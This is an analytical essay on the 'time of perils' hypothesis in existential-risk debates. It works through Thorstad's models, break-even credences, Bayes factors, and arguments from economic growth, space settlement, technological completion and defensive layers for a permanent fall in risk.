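The models start with a joint prior for all the rates of risk. The rates are correlated, so learning that one is high makes it more likely that the others are too. Only the natural background rate has a direct empirical basis, which is the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updates the prior with forecasts of extinction by 2100 from several groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, and leaves out each group in turn to check how much the results depend on it.

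The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 1% in a case labelled "post-alignment" to about 49% in a version of the causal model. If the hazard were constant, that would be about 0.1% and 6.5% per century. The gap between the models is wider than the uncertainty within any one of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes the gap almost entirely to the choice of model structure and, if that is right, a single figure for the long-run risk mostly reflects that choice.

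The forecasts could hardly have settled the matter, since they stop at 2100 and the structures differ mainly in what they imply about later centuries. They are also opinions about extinction, while the models are about collapse. The paper includes a parameter for how closely the two correspond, but updating on the forecasts barely changes its estimate.

The range from 1% to 49% may also overstate the effect of mathematical form. The label "post-alignment" suggests that the lowest figure assumes people have already learned how to make AI systems pursue the goals humans intend. If so, part of the gap comes from an assumption about the world, which evidence could support or undermine.

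The paper's horizon of 1,000 years is also a thousand times shorter than the million years in the strong version, so even its lowest figure gives little support for a permanent fall. Surviving those 1,000 years would be only weak evidence about which model was right. The probability of survival is 99% on the most optimistic figure and 51% on the most pessimistic, which gives a Bayes factor of only about two in favour of the optimistic one.

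## Work out how much credence is needed and how strong an argument must be

A credence of one in a million can be negligible or decisive, depending on how much value it multiplies. *High risk, low reward* contains two models for working out which it is. Both measure value in centuries of human life, with v as the value of one century, and assume that nothing of value happens after extinction.

### Two models of a cut in risk

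Thorstad takes the Simple Model from Ord. The hazard is r in every century, so by the sum worked out earlier for a constant floor, the future has an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. At a hazard of 20% the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's hazard by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. Its value follows in three steps:

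1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century and the expected value of the later ones, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
3. The programme is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the hazard is 20% or 2%, because a higher hazard leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. But a programme that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the hazard is high. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century at a hazard of 2%, but only a twentieth of a century at 20%.

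In the Time of Perils model, the hazard is r for N centuries and then drops to the floor, r_l. The future after the drop is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and the same three steps give the value of the programme:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor, is the added chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. This second term shrinks quickly as N grows. Someone who faces a 20% daily risk of death for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving today, but if the same risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they spend.

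(Readers who check the paper will find a slip. Its text gives 160 centuries as the value of a 10% cut with two dangerous centuries and a floor of 0.1%. The formula and the paper's own table give 16, and 160 for a floor of 0.01%.)

### The break-even credence

Take a hazard of 20%, one dangerous century, a floor of one in 10,000 and a 10% cut. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, the cut is worth 0.02 + 0.02 × 9,999, or 200 centuries. If the hazard stays at 20% for ever, it is worth 0.1. With a credence of p in the hypothesis and the rest in constant risk, the two contribute equally when

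p × 200 = (1 − p) × 0.1

This gives a break-even credence of about one in 2,000. With a floor of one in 100 million, the cut is worth two million centuries and the break-even credence drops to about one in 20 million. The table shows the results for other floors, and its last column shows them for a dangerous period of a different length.

| Floor per century | Value of the cut if the hypothesis is true, in centuries | Break-even credence | Expected value at 1% credence, in centuries | Break-even credence with 20 dangerous centuries |
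|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 21 | 0.12 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 200 | 0.3 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.1 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 200 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 million | 1 in 20 million | 20,000 | 1 in 290,000 |

When the floor r_l is low, the break-even odds are approximately r_l/[r(1 − r)^(N−1)], which doesn't depend on the size of the cut. With a single dangerous century, this is the floor divided by the present hazard, so a ten-thousandfold fall needs a credence of about one in 10,000.

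For the strong version, with three dangerous centuries and a floor of one in 50,000, the cut is worth about 640 centuries and the break-even credence is about one in 6,400. Thorstad's figure of one in a million is far below this, and would make the hypothesis contribute less than 1% as much as constant risk. At a credence of 1%, it contributes 64 times as much. In the previous section's worked example, the same person's credence was one in two million before granting the recent rise and 1% afterwards, so whether the hypothesis contributes more than constant risk depends on which of the two one uses.

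At the break-even point of one in 2,000, the expected value of the cut only doubles, from 0.1 centuries to 0.2, so passing that point isn't enough to make the value astronomical.

The lowest floors also matter only if the future can be long enough to benefit from them. With a floor of one in 100 million per century, humanity would expect to last ten billion years, longer than the Sun will keep shining as it does now. If only the next million years count, the cut is worth about 200 centuries with that floor and 126 centuries with a floor of one in 10,000. The break-even credences are then one in 2,000 and one in 1,300, so the lower floor makes little difference.

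Without such a limit, one could defend any credence by imagining a deep enough fall. To prevent this, credence has to drop as the fall gets deeper, and a single number for "the time of perils" doesn't show how quickly it drops. If credence halves with each further tenfold fall, the expected contribution still grows fivefold each time, so the deepest falls dominate. They hardly matter if credence drops a hundredfold each time, because the contribution then shrinks tenfold.

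### Keep the danger and the long future in the same world

Someone who gives equal credence to the previous section's two worlds, one with a 40% hazard in every century and the other almost perfectly safe, can overestimate the value of a cut in risk by a factor of 1,000 if they average the worlds first. If the safe world's hazard is one in 10,000 per century, the average hazard is about 20% and the average future lasts about 5,000 centuries. A 10% cut then seems to remove two percentage points of risk, which would make it worth 100 centuries. But the Simple Model applies to each world separately, and in both the cut is worth 0.1 centuries.

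In a real time of perils, existential risk is high now and later falls permanently. The present danger and the long future then occur in the same scenario, so it is legitimate to multiply them. The credence to compare with the break-even figure is therefore the credence that risk actually falls, excluding the chance that it was always low.

Thorstad found a related mistake in a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They multiplied separate estimates of the number of catastrophes, the size of the cut and the life-years at stake. They put the last at 10^16 (ten billion people for a million years). With 0.02 catastrophes expected per century, each life-year saved costs 12.5 cents. But if the total hazard is 20% in every century, people who survive this century can expect only five centuries,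 counting this one, instead of 10,000. For a cut that lasts only this century, the cost per life-year rises to $250, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

Under the time of perils hypothesis, if one dangerous century is followed by a risk floor of one in 10,000 per century, survivors can expect 10,000 centuries. At full credence in the hypothesis, the cost returns to the original 12.5 cents. At a credence of 1% it is about $12, and at one in a million it is still $250. The cost falls below the $100 benchmark once credence exceeds about one in 1,300.

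Even a real fall in risk might not make the long future depend on today's efforts. A participant in the discussion of Thorstad's argument imagined a 10% risk of extinction over the next decade and almost none afterwards. A programme that removed the whole risk would still do very little if it only delayed extinction by a second, which for ten billion people adds about 317 years of life in total. The participant thought that astronomically valuable futures might be plausible but very hard to make more likely. Chappell replied that it seems reasonably credible to him that humanity can secure such a future by getting through this century. Thorstad's formula assumes this by treating every catastrophe avoided this century as avoided for good, apart from the ordinary risk in later centuries.

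### Growth and later dangers

Assuming that every century has the same value ignores the possibility that later centuries hold more people or better lives. Muñoz Morán calculated what a cut in risk is worth under several patterns of growth, using years instead of centuries. The table shows his results, in years of life at today's level, for a cut of one part in 10,000 that lasts five years. The break-even credences in the last column follow from his figures.

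| Growth in the value of a year | Constant risk | Time of perils | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 1 in 19 |
| Linear | 0.0027 | 0.91 | 1 in 330 |
| Quadratic | 0.025 | 182 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Cubic | 0.34 | 54,600 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Fast, then levelling off | 180 | 8,620 | 1 in 49 |

His worked example has a floor of about 1% a century, which matches the first row. The figure in that row is close to the one in 21 found above for the same floor. With cubic growth, which might happen if settlers spread through space in all directions, the needed credence is more than 8,000 times lower. Fast growth that then levels off changes the break-even figure less, because much of the gain comes early enough for humanity to enjoy it even under constant risk.

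*High risk, low reward* advises caution about cubic growth. Population forecasts point towards decline. Cubic growth would require settlers to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries, and it would have to begin soon to add much to the value of reducing risk today.

Muñoz Morán also tried a future with a second dangerous period. This lowered the value of the cut by only about a fifth, so a defender doesn't have to rule out every relapse. The cut was much less valuable under a gradual decline in risk. With his settings and no growth, its value was only about 5% higher than under constant risk. Someone confident that risk will decline somehow may therefore have very little credence in a fast and deep fall, which is the credence that matters.

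### Is "probably false" enough?

In an early version of his paper, Thorstad argued that the hypothesis is probably false, and concluded that a high hazard may count against the view that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Chappell objected that this doesn't follow, since people insure their houses against fire even though a fire is improbable. If one model makes the stakes enormous and deserves even 1% credence, it can dominate the expected value whatever the models with the other 99% imply. To show that the stakes are low, a critic must show that the most favourable model is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell uses the term "best model fallacy" for calculating the value from the most likely model alone.

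The arithmetic supports him. At a credence of 1% and a floor of one in 10,000, the hypothesis supplies about 95% of the expected value of the cut. But the size of the stakes depends on the floor. With this floor, the cut's total expected value is 2.1 centuries, which is 21 times its value under constant risk but far from astronomical. With a floor of one in 100 million, it is 20,000 centuries.

Chappell adds that a favourable model can lose its influence if another model reverses the stakes. Suppose a safe future might be a permanent tyranny, as bad as a good future would be good. If someone gives each possibility 0.5% credence, the two cancel. Another participant pointed out that the opposing possibility need not be a single outcome of equal size, since many moderately bad outcomes could add up to the same amount. An expected value is a sum over all the possibilities, so one large positive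 term does not determine its size.

The participant who worried about mere delay also questioned where the weights come from. If seven-year-olds were asked whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, 20 or 200, 60% might correctly choose 2 and the rest split equally between the other two. The weighted average would then be 45.2, which is absurd, and most of it comes from the 200 option. A person who gives every model at least a few per cent credence out of modesty will make the same mistake, because the models with the highest stakes will always dominate the average. Chappell agrees that some high-stakes claims deserve negligible credence, such as a stranger's promise of astronomical rewards in return for your wallet, but he finds a permanent fall in existential risk far more credible.

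### What each concession costs

Thorstad has two main answers to Chappell. The first is his complaint, described earlier, that defenders of the hypothesis name a small credence instead of arguing for it. The second is that each such reply weakens their case. Thorstad describes his strategy as shedding zeroes. Advocates claim that reducing existential risk is many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, and he raises a series of objections that each remove a few of those orders. Someone who replies that an objection is only 99% likely to be right keeps the conclusion but gives up two orders of magnitude. Thorstad allows that the conclusion may survive one such reply, depending on the numbers, but doubts that it would survive a dozen.

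Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which falling birth rates leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. At ten billion lives a century, 30 billion is worth three centuries. Even if risk fell permanently, cutting it by a tenth would then be worth about 0.06 centuries instead of 200. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the projection might be wrong, and that a 10% chance of a steady population still makes the cut worth about 20 centuries if risk falls. If the defender also has only a 1% credence in the fall and a 10% credence in the ethical theory behind the calculation, the value drops to 0.02 centuries, less than the cut is worth under constant risk. But with a risk floor of one in 100 million and no limit on the length of the future, the same three probabilities still leave 200 centuries. Thorstad's strategy therefore works well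 against moderate versions of the hypothesis, but against the most extreme ones it also needs a reason to give them much less credence.

Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that one may have to believe in a version of the case where advanced AI ends the danger and makes reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. Six premises concern the present danger, five concern a lasting fall in risk, five concern the size and goodness of the future, and two concern ethics. If all 18 were necessary and independent, a 50% credence in each would give the whole case a credence of 0.00038%, or about one in 260,000. A 75% credence in each would give 0.56%, and it would take about 77% in each to reach 1%.

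Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence is reasonable, and says that anyone who relies on this case alone must accept being guided by probabilities below 1%. It also warns that the premises are provisional and the multiplication is only an illustration. Much of the list concerns something other than a permanent fall. For someone who already accepts that the present is dangerous, only the five premises about the lasting fall bear on the hypothesis. Multiplying them gives about 3% if each is 50% likely, and about 24% if each is 75% likely. The lower figure for the whole case already includes doubts about ethics and the value of the future, so reducing it further for those doubts would count them twice.

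Small probabilities are a bigger problem for people who don't simply maximise expected value. Some philosophers and mathematicians have recommended ignoring any probability below a threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, Émile Borel one in a million, and Bradley Monton 5 in 10^16. The programme in the example lowers this century's hazard by two percentage points, so at the break-even credence of one in 2,000, its chance of securing the long future is one in 100,000, about the same as Condorcet's threshold.

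Real programmes would achieve much less. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, that $1 billion of careful spending has a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Using that lower bound and a 1% credence that a long and safe future would follow, the chance of securing that future is one in ten million. This is below Borel's threshold but about 200 million times Monton's.

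### Whose prior is the default?

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and used 1% as an illustration for people who already give the hypothesis about that much credence. He wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks its probability is negligible. He added that the published paper calls the arguments for the hypothesis only "inconclusive" and does not claim that its probability is tiny.

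Thorstad explained that he chose the word "inconclusive" so that readers could decide for themselves how weak the arguments are. His paper did not justify a particular probability, and he thought referees would have made him remove one. He added that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that most of them are more sceptical of the claims he criticises than he is. Another participant replied that an author can tell readers how low their credence would have to be without stating his own. That seems right, because the formula in *High risk, low reward* gives the threshold in one line, whereas "inconclusive" could describe a credence of 10% or one in a billion.

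Chappell and Thorstad's dispute over the burden of proof depends on which claims count as strong and implausible. Chappell would include some of Thorstad's assumptions, such as near-certainty that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. He thinks anyone on either side who wants to change someone else's mind has to offer an argument. Declining to give any probability doesn't avoid this burden, because in practice it gives the hypothesis no weight.

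Chappell is right that neither prior wins by default, but his rule requires more of the hypothesis's defenders than he admits. People who want governments or donors to spend money because risk might fall permanently are trying to change minds, so a reader with no settled opinion can fairly ask them where the 1% comes from. The reader can also ask Thorstad where one in a million comes from. A count of past cases is useful because both sides can check it without first agreeing on what sounds plausible.

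### How large the Bayes factor must be

The table gives the Bayes factor needed to raise each prior probability to each of three credences. The prior in the first row comes from applying Laplace's rule to fifty harms that rose, none of which fell permanently.

| Prior | To reach 1 in 2,000 | To reach 1% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 52 | None needed | None needed | 51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | None needed | 10 | 1,000 |
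| 1 in a million | 500 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 500,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

Ordinary evidence often shifts the odds by more than a factor of 10,000. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling somebody his name. Before he speaks, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Hearing his name has shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, twice the factor needed to raise the time of perils hypothesis from one in a billion to 1%.

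The factor is so large because people who give a false name have about a million to choose from. If 5% of people lied about their names and chose the false name at random, someone who isn't called Mark Xu would give that name once in 20 million times. A famous name would be weaker evidence, since liars and jokers choose it more often.

The parody *Weak Evidence is Common* describes the opposite case. Someone asks the narrator whether he is evil, and he says no. Evil people would also say no, so his answer has a Bayes factor of less than two.

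### Can an argument about the far future be that strong?

An argument for a permanent fall is somewhere between these two answers. If mistaken arguments about the far future were spread evenly over a million possible futures, an argument for a permanent fall would be excellent evidence for it. But mistaken arguments probably cluster around futures that people hope for or that would justify their work. Safety after a short struggle is an attractive ending, so clever people would probably find arguments for it even if it weren't going to happen.

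How strong an argument must be also depends on why the prior is low. If the prior is low only because there are many possible futures, as there are many possible names, good evidence for one of them can raise its probability very quickly. The argument must be stronger if the prior is low because similar harms have repeatedly fallen and then risen again, since people probably had good arguments that many of those harms would stay low too.

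A Bayes factor can be estimated from a track record. In the twentieth century, international campaigns set out to eradicate yellow fever, yaws, malaria and smallpox, and only the smallpox campaign succeeded. Expert arguments good enough to start a campaign were therefore followed by success at odds of about 1 to 3. If humans have had about 300 infectious diseases and have eradicated one, the odds without such an argument are about 1 to 299, which gives a Bayes factor of about 100. This figure is very rough, because it rests on one success and the smallpox campaign helped to make its own forecast come true. The smallpox experts could examine the virus, test the vaccine and watch the disease disappear from one country after another. Nobody can test whether a fall in existential risk will last for a million years, so an argument that it will would have to be unusually good to reach even the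 same factor.

Four independent arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 10, have a combined factor of 10,000, but independence is hard to get. Hearing Mark Xu repeat his name to a second person adds little evidence that the name is real, because any reason he had to lie the first time still applies. Suppose every argument for a permanent fall relies on the same assumption, such as that defences will eventually beat weapons. Suppose also that, if the hypothesis is false, there is a 5% chance that this assumption looks sound anyway and makes all the arguments look good. Their combined factor then can't exceed 20, however many there are.

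A combined factor of 100 raises a prior of one in 10,000 to 1%, but a prior of one in a million to only one in 10,000. At that lower credence, with one dangerous century and a floor of one in 10,000, the hypothesis would add 0.02 centuries to the value of the cut, a fifth of what constant risk contributes. With a floor of one in 100 million, it would add 200 centuries, but only if the prior for that much deeper fall were still one in a million.

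## Test the arguments for a permanent fall

In 1963 Sri Lanka had good reasons to expect malaria to stay down, and six years later it had half a million cases. An argument for a permanent fall in existential risk therefore has to do more than name something that pushes the risk down. To overturn a low prior, it has to pass four tests:

1. Cause: why will the hazard fall?
2. Depth: why will it fall thousands of times over, within a few centuries, and not just by half?
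3. Permanence: why will it stay down when governments, budgets and worries change?
4. Coverage: why will the same cause also deal with dangers that nobody has invented yet?

Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united, which could cause a permanent fall in risk. *High risk, low reward* quantifies the benefit of unity. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone equally, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so safety would become at most 20 times as important to it. Even if the hazard fell in proportion, it would fall at most 20-fold, far short of the ten-thousandfold fall needed to pass the depth test.

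### How a mechanism changes the reference class

A good mechanism for a permanent fall in existential risk gives us a reason to compare the risk with smallpox, whose source people removed, instead of malaria in Sri Lanka, which they held down by constant spraying. The same reasoning applies to a riverside town that floods about once a decade. If the town builds a wall, the best guide to its future is the record of other walled towns, which sometimes flood because people neglect the wall or the water comes over the top. If the whole town moves up a hill, the best guide is the record of hill towns, which hardly ever flood.

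Let M be the claim that a certain mechanism will operate, and T the time of perils hypothesis. Then

P(T) = P(M) × P(T | M) + P(not-M) × P(T | not-M)

Suppose someone gives M a credence of 5% and would give T a credence of 50% if M were true. They must then give T at least 2.5%, however rare permanent falls are in general. A sceptic who accepts the 50% but keeps T at one in a million can give M at most two in a million.

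The formula alone does not determine which of them should change their mind. If there is good direct evidence for the mechanism, one in a million was too low for T. If the 5% was a guess, the long record of relapses is a reason to lower it. So changing the reference class is legitimate when people can check the mechanism without assuming the result they hope for. The townspeople can measure the height of the hill, but intending to stay dry does not put their town in the class of towns that never flood. The new reference class must also include failures. For smallpox, the class is every disease that experts set out to eradicate, most of which still exist.

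### Growth and spending on safety

Rich people generally pay more than poor people to avoid danger. The most fully developed argument for a permanent fall starts from this fact. In the original version of 2020, Aschenbrenner divided the workforce between producing consumer goods and producing safety, and assumed that

hazard = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and δ̄, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they move workers from consumption to safety. If C and H both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). When ε is larger than β, growth alone makes the world more dangerous, and the hazard falls only if the shift of workers outweighs the effect of growth. Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if the effect of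 growth is large and research quickly becomes less productive.

Thorstad thought in 2022 that this was probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he objected that most of the danger comes from new technology, not consumption. Engineered diseases become more dangerous as biologists learn to make organisms, whatever people buy. Safety research can also create dangers. A society that learned to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it, which is why Ord thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea.

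The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the objection about consumption by making technology the source of danger:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the highest consumption that people could have. The fraction of it that they actually consume is x, and they give up the rest for safety. Actual consumption C is therefore A × x, and replacing x with C/A gives

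hazard = δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α)

If β is larger than α, a society that keeps its consumption fixed and spends all the gains from new technology on safety becomes safer. But people want to consume some of the gains. How they divide them depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that if policy is optimal by people's own preferences, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero, and if γ is exactly 1, it falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. They allow for natural risk separately.

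They illustrate the result with a simulation in which technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for another 25 years or so to nearly 0.2% a year, and then falls towards zero. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is about 65%.

This model does very well on permanence, since the hazard keeps falling without limit. It does much worse on depth. In the long run, with technology growing at a rate g, the hazard falls each year by

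g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

In the simulation this is 0.4% a year. The hazard is still about 4% per century three centuries after its peak. The table shows results for different values of γ, with the other settings unchanged.

| γ | Long-run fall in the hazard per year | Time to fall ten-thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% | about 9,700 years |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | about 2,300 years |
| 3 | 1.0% | about 920 years |
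| 10 | 1.6% | about 560 years |

No value of γ brings the time below 460 years. The model therefore supports a slow, endless fall, but the strong version of the hypothesis requires a quick fall to a very low floor. Someone could find the model convincing and still give the strong version very little credence.

The model also requires technology to keep growing for an extremely long time. After 2,300 years of growth at 2% a year, technology would have advanced by a factor of about 10^20 and consumption would be 100 million times today's. *High risk, low reward* points out that such extrapolations become strange. If world income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 11,000 years. With slower growth, the result can disappear. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, the simulation's settings give humanity a chance of surviving forever only if k is greater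 than 5, so even cubic growth is too slow.

Thorstad made a related criticism of the 2020 version in the discussion of his post. He argued that Aschenbrenner had described how safety research could reduce the hazard but had not shown that it would do so fast enough, since the theorem includes the required speed as a condition. In the newer version, whether the hazard falls fast enough depends largely on the assumption that β is larger than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption by pointing out that otherwise people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would destroy civilization in another way. That is a reason to leave the case where β is not larger than α out of a study of how fast to grow, but it isn't evidence that the case is false.

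Another difficulty is that nobody chooses x for the whole world. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would like the others to pay for it. A selfish country with 5% of the world's people might give the loss from a catastrophe only a twentieth of its proper weight. If policy in the model did the same, today's hazard would not change, because in the simulation nobody has yet begun to give up consumption for safety. But by the model's formulas people would begin about a century later, when the hazard had passed 1% a year. The hazard would still fall at 0.4% a year in the long run, but from a level more than ten times as high as under the best policy. The chance of surviving for ever would drop from 65% to a few per cent at most.

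Rivalry between countries could do more damage than neglect. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, Shulman argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. He thought that rivals who solved this problem and understood the dangers could have both low risk and high consumption. Growth would then matter less than whatever ended the rivalry. A rich country can afford more weapons as well as more safety, and the fall in nuclear warheads since 1986 came from the end of the Cold War more than from wealth.

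The coverage test is the hardest for this argument to pass, because a single equation with fixed constants stands for every technology that people will ever invent. One new weapon that is cheap to build and expensive to defend against could change the constants. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls the hazard equation in the 2020 version a vast simplification, and concludes that the paper should move an undecided reader only a little towards its conclusions, which implies a Bayes factor not far above 1. A December 2025 version of the paper argues that total risk is usually lowest when technological growth is above zero. This result is also about how fast to grow, and is not separate evidence for a ten-thousandfold fall.

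### Settling space

If people lived on many worlds, a disaster that destroyed one would leave the others. Sagan thought that every surviving civilization would have to spread into space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other long-term option. The argument is appealing because the chance of losing every world is the product of the separate chances of losing each one, so it can become very small even if no single world gets much safer.

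If ten settlements each have a 10% chance of failing in any century, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If survivors also resettle the failed settlements before each new century begins, humanity has a 99.9999% chance of lasting another million years.

Now add a common cause, something that destroys every settlement at once with a probability of one in 1,000 per century. The hazard becomes

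0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1^10

which is almost exactly 0.001. The chance of lasting a million years drops to about one in 22,000. The common cause has set the floor, and more settlements can't lower it.

| Settlements | Hazard per century if failures are independent | Hazard per century with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.101% |
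| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^100 | 0.1% |

The risk can fall to a floor of one in 50,000 only if the common cause is that rare too. Each settlement may keep its 10% risk, but no more than about one part in 5,000 of that risk can come from anything that strikes all the settlements together.

The calculation also gives a permanent fall only if survivors are always willing and able to replace settlements that fail. Without replacement, the last of ten settlements fails after only about 2,800 years on average, even if they fail independently.

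Fossils give this argument its own reference class. In 2007 Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan studied fossils of sea-floor animals spanning about 500 million years and found that widespread genera survived better than local ones for most of that time. The advantage was weaker in mass extinctions, when the whole ocean changed at once. Spreading out therefore seems to protect living things more from local dangers than from global ones.

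Most of the risk Ord describes is not confined to one planet. *High risk, low reward* notes that he puts the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand this century. Removing climate risk and all natural risk would lower his total from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Most of the rest comes from dangers that people create, and people could carry some of these from one planet to another. Thorstad asks whether a group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease would really be unable to get it to Mars.

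A participant in the discussion of Thorstad's post thought that Martians might well survive a deadly disease on Earth, because they would live behind airlocks, monitor their air closely and hear that people on Earth were dying. Thorstad replied that people on Earth would also have some warning, so such a disease would not kill all of them either. He said that pessimists worry about a disease that infects everybody silently before it kills anyone, and that a few infected travellers could take such a disease to Mars. The participant answered that each extra settlement gives people more time to find a silent infection. Another participant pointed out that settlements would help against a disease that escaped from a laboratory by accident, since nobody would be trying to spread it.

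Thorstad accepts that people spread over many light years would be much safer, because nothing travels faster than light, so distant settlements could have years to prepare. But he expects spreading that far to take many millennia, and the strong version allows only a few centuries. His critic imagined that each settlement founds another every century, which would give about a thousand settlements after ten centuries and a million after twenty. Thorstad found this too fast, since the nearest star system is more than four light years away. The critic replied that asteroids and artificial habitats would do as well as planets, and that about ten settlements would be enough to protect against any disaster not deliberately aimed at every one of them.

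The delay matters because humanity has to survive it. If existential risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is only 11%. People could settle Mars much sooner than another star system, but their weapons and diseases could also reach it sooner.

Expanding into space could also add dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that it would make catastrophic war more likely. One participant thought that people could probably send weapons across astronomical distances but would find it hard to build trust across them. If settlements fight one another, their failures are not independent, so multiplying their separate risks no longer gives the large fall in total risk that the argument relied on.

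### A finite stock of dangerous technologies

The coverage test is difficult because people keep inventing things that could bring new dangers. But the number of important technologies may be limited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that is possible. After that, no new invention could bring a new danger, and a civilization that had survived until then would have survived every invention.

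This is a good answer on coverage, and it doesn't require people to become wiser. In the discussion of Thorstad's argument, one participant relied partly on this idea and thought there might not be many technologies left to find. If so, the dangerous period could be short.

Bostrom himself supplied the main objection. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear bombs require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists did the research. If anyone could have made a bomb from common materials, Bostrom argues, civilization might not have survived the discovery. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. If the urn contains a black ball,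 emptying the urn does not make people safe, because they are certain to draw that ball.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems of cooperation, and people have many different motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so it need not mean extinction. The hypothesis is consistent with a permanent fall in existential risk, but it implies that the fall would have to come from better policing and world governance, not just from running out of inventions.

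Even if the urn holds no black ball, running out of inventions explains only why new dangers stop arriving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of developing a technology from the danger of having it. The first ends when invention ends, but the second remains. Suppose there are 500 dangerous technologies, as in Sittler's example, and each still poses a risk of one in a million per century after people have learned to live with it. Together they set a floor of about one in 2,000 per century on total risk. For that floor to be as low as one in 50,000, the average technology could pose a risk of no more than one in 25 million per century.

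Nobody knows how many dangerous technologies remain to be discovered, or how quickly people will find them. If few remained, we would expect new dangers to be getting rarer. But people developed nuclear weapons in 1945 and genetic engineering in the 1970s, only a few decades apart, after 2,000 centuries without either. The best evidence that few remain would be a long period of active research that produced no new dangers, and that has not happened yet.

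### Technologies that protect

Instead of waiting for dangerous inventions to run out, people could invent defences. Shulman gives a list of these in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post about how heavily to discount the future. Leaving aside two items about AI, he expects that:

- wealth and technology will make civilization immune to natural disasters
- cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization will make it immune to biological threats
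- countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive a nuclear winter
- cheap local production will let industry regrow after a disruption
- settlements in space will protect against local disasters

He thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state of this kind. Even a 50% chance would only halve its life expectancy compared with certain safety, which is a small difference in orders of magnitude. He argues that a critic can conclude that life expectancy is short only by being far more than 99% confident that nobody will ever reach such a state.

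The items on the list could lower risk further than one might expect, because the effects of independent defences multiply, as those of independent settlements do. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 this century. Lowering that risk alone to one in 50,000 would mean dividing it by about 1,700. Three independent layers of defence could do this even if none were close to perfect. If each stopped 92% of the threats that reached it, only about one threat in 2,000 (0.08^3) would get past all three.

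But this works only if the layers fail independently. If one event in 1,000 would defeat the detectors, the barriers and the sterilization together, for example because the attacker designed the disease with all three in mind, the combined defence can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1,000. Asteroid defences don't face an attacker who can study them and change plans, so the first item on Shulman's list is much more secure than the second.

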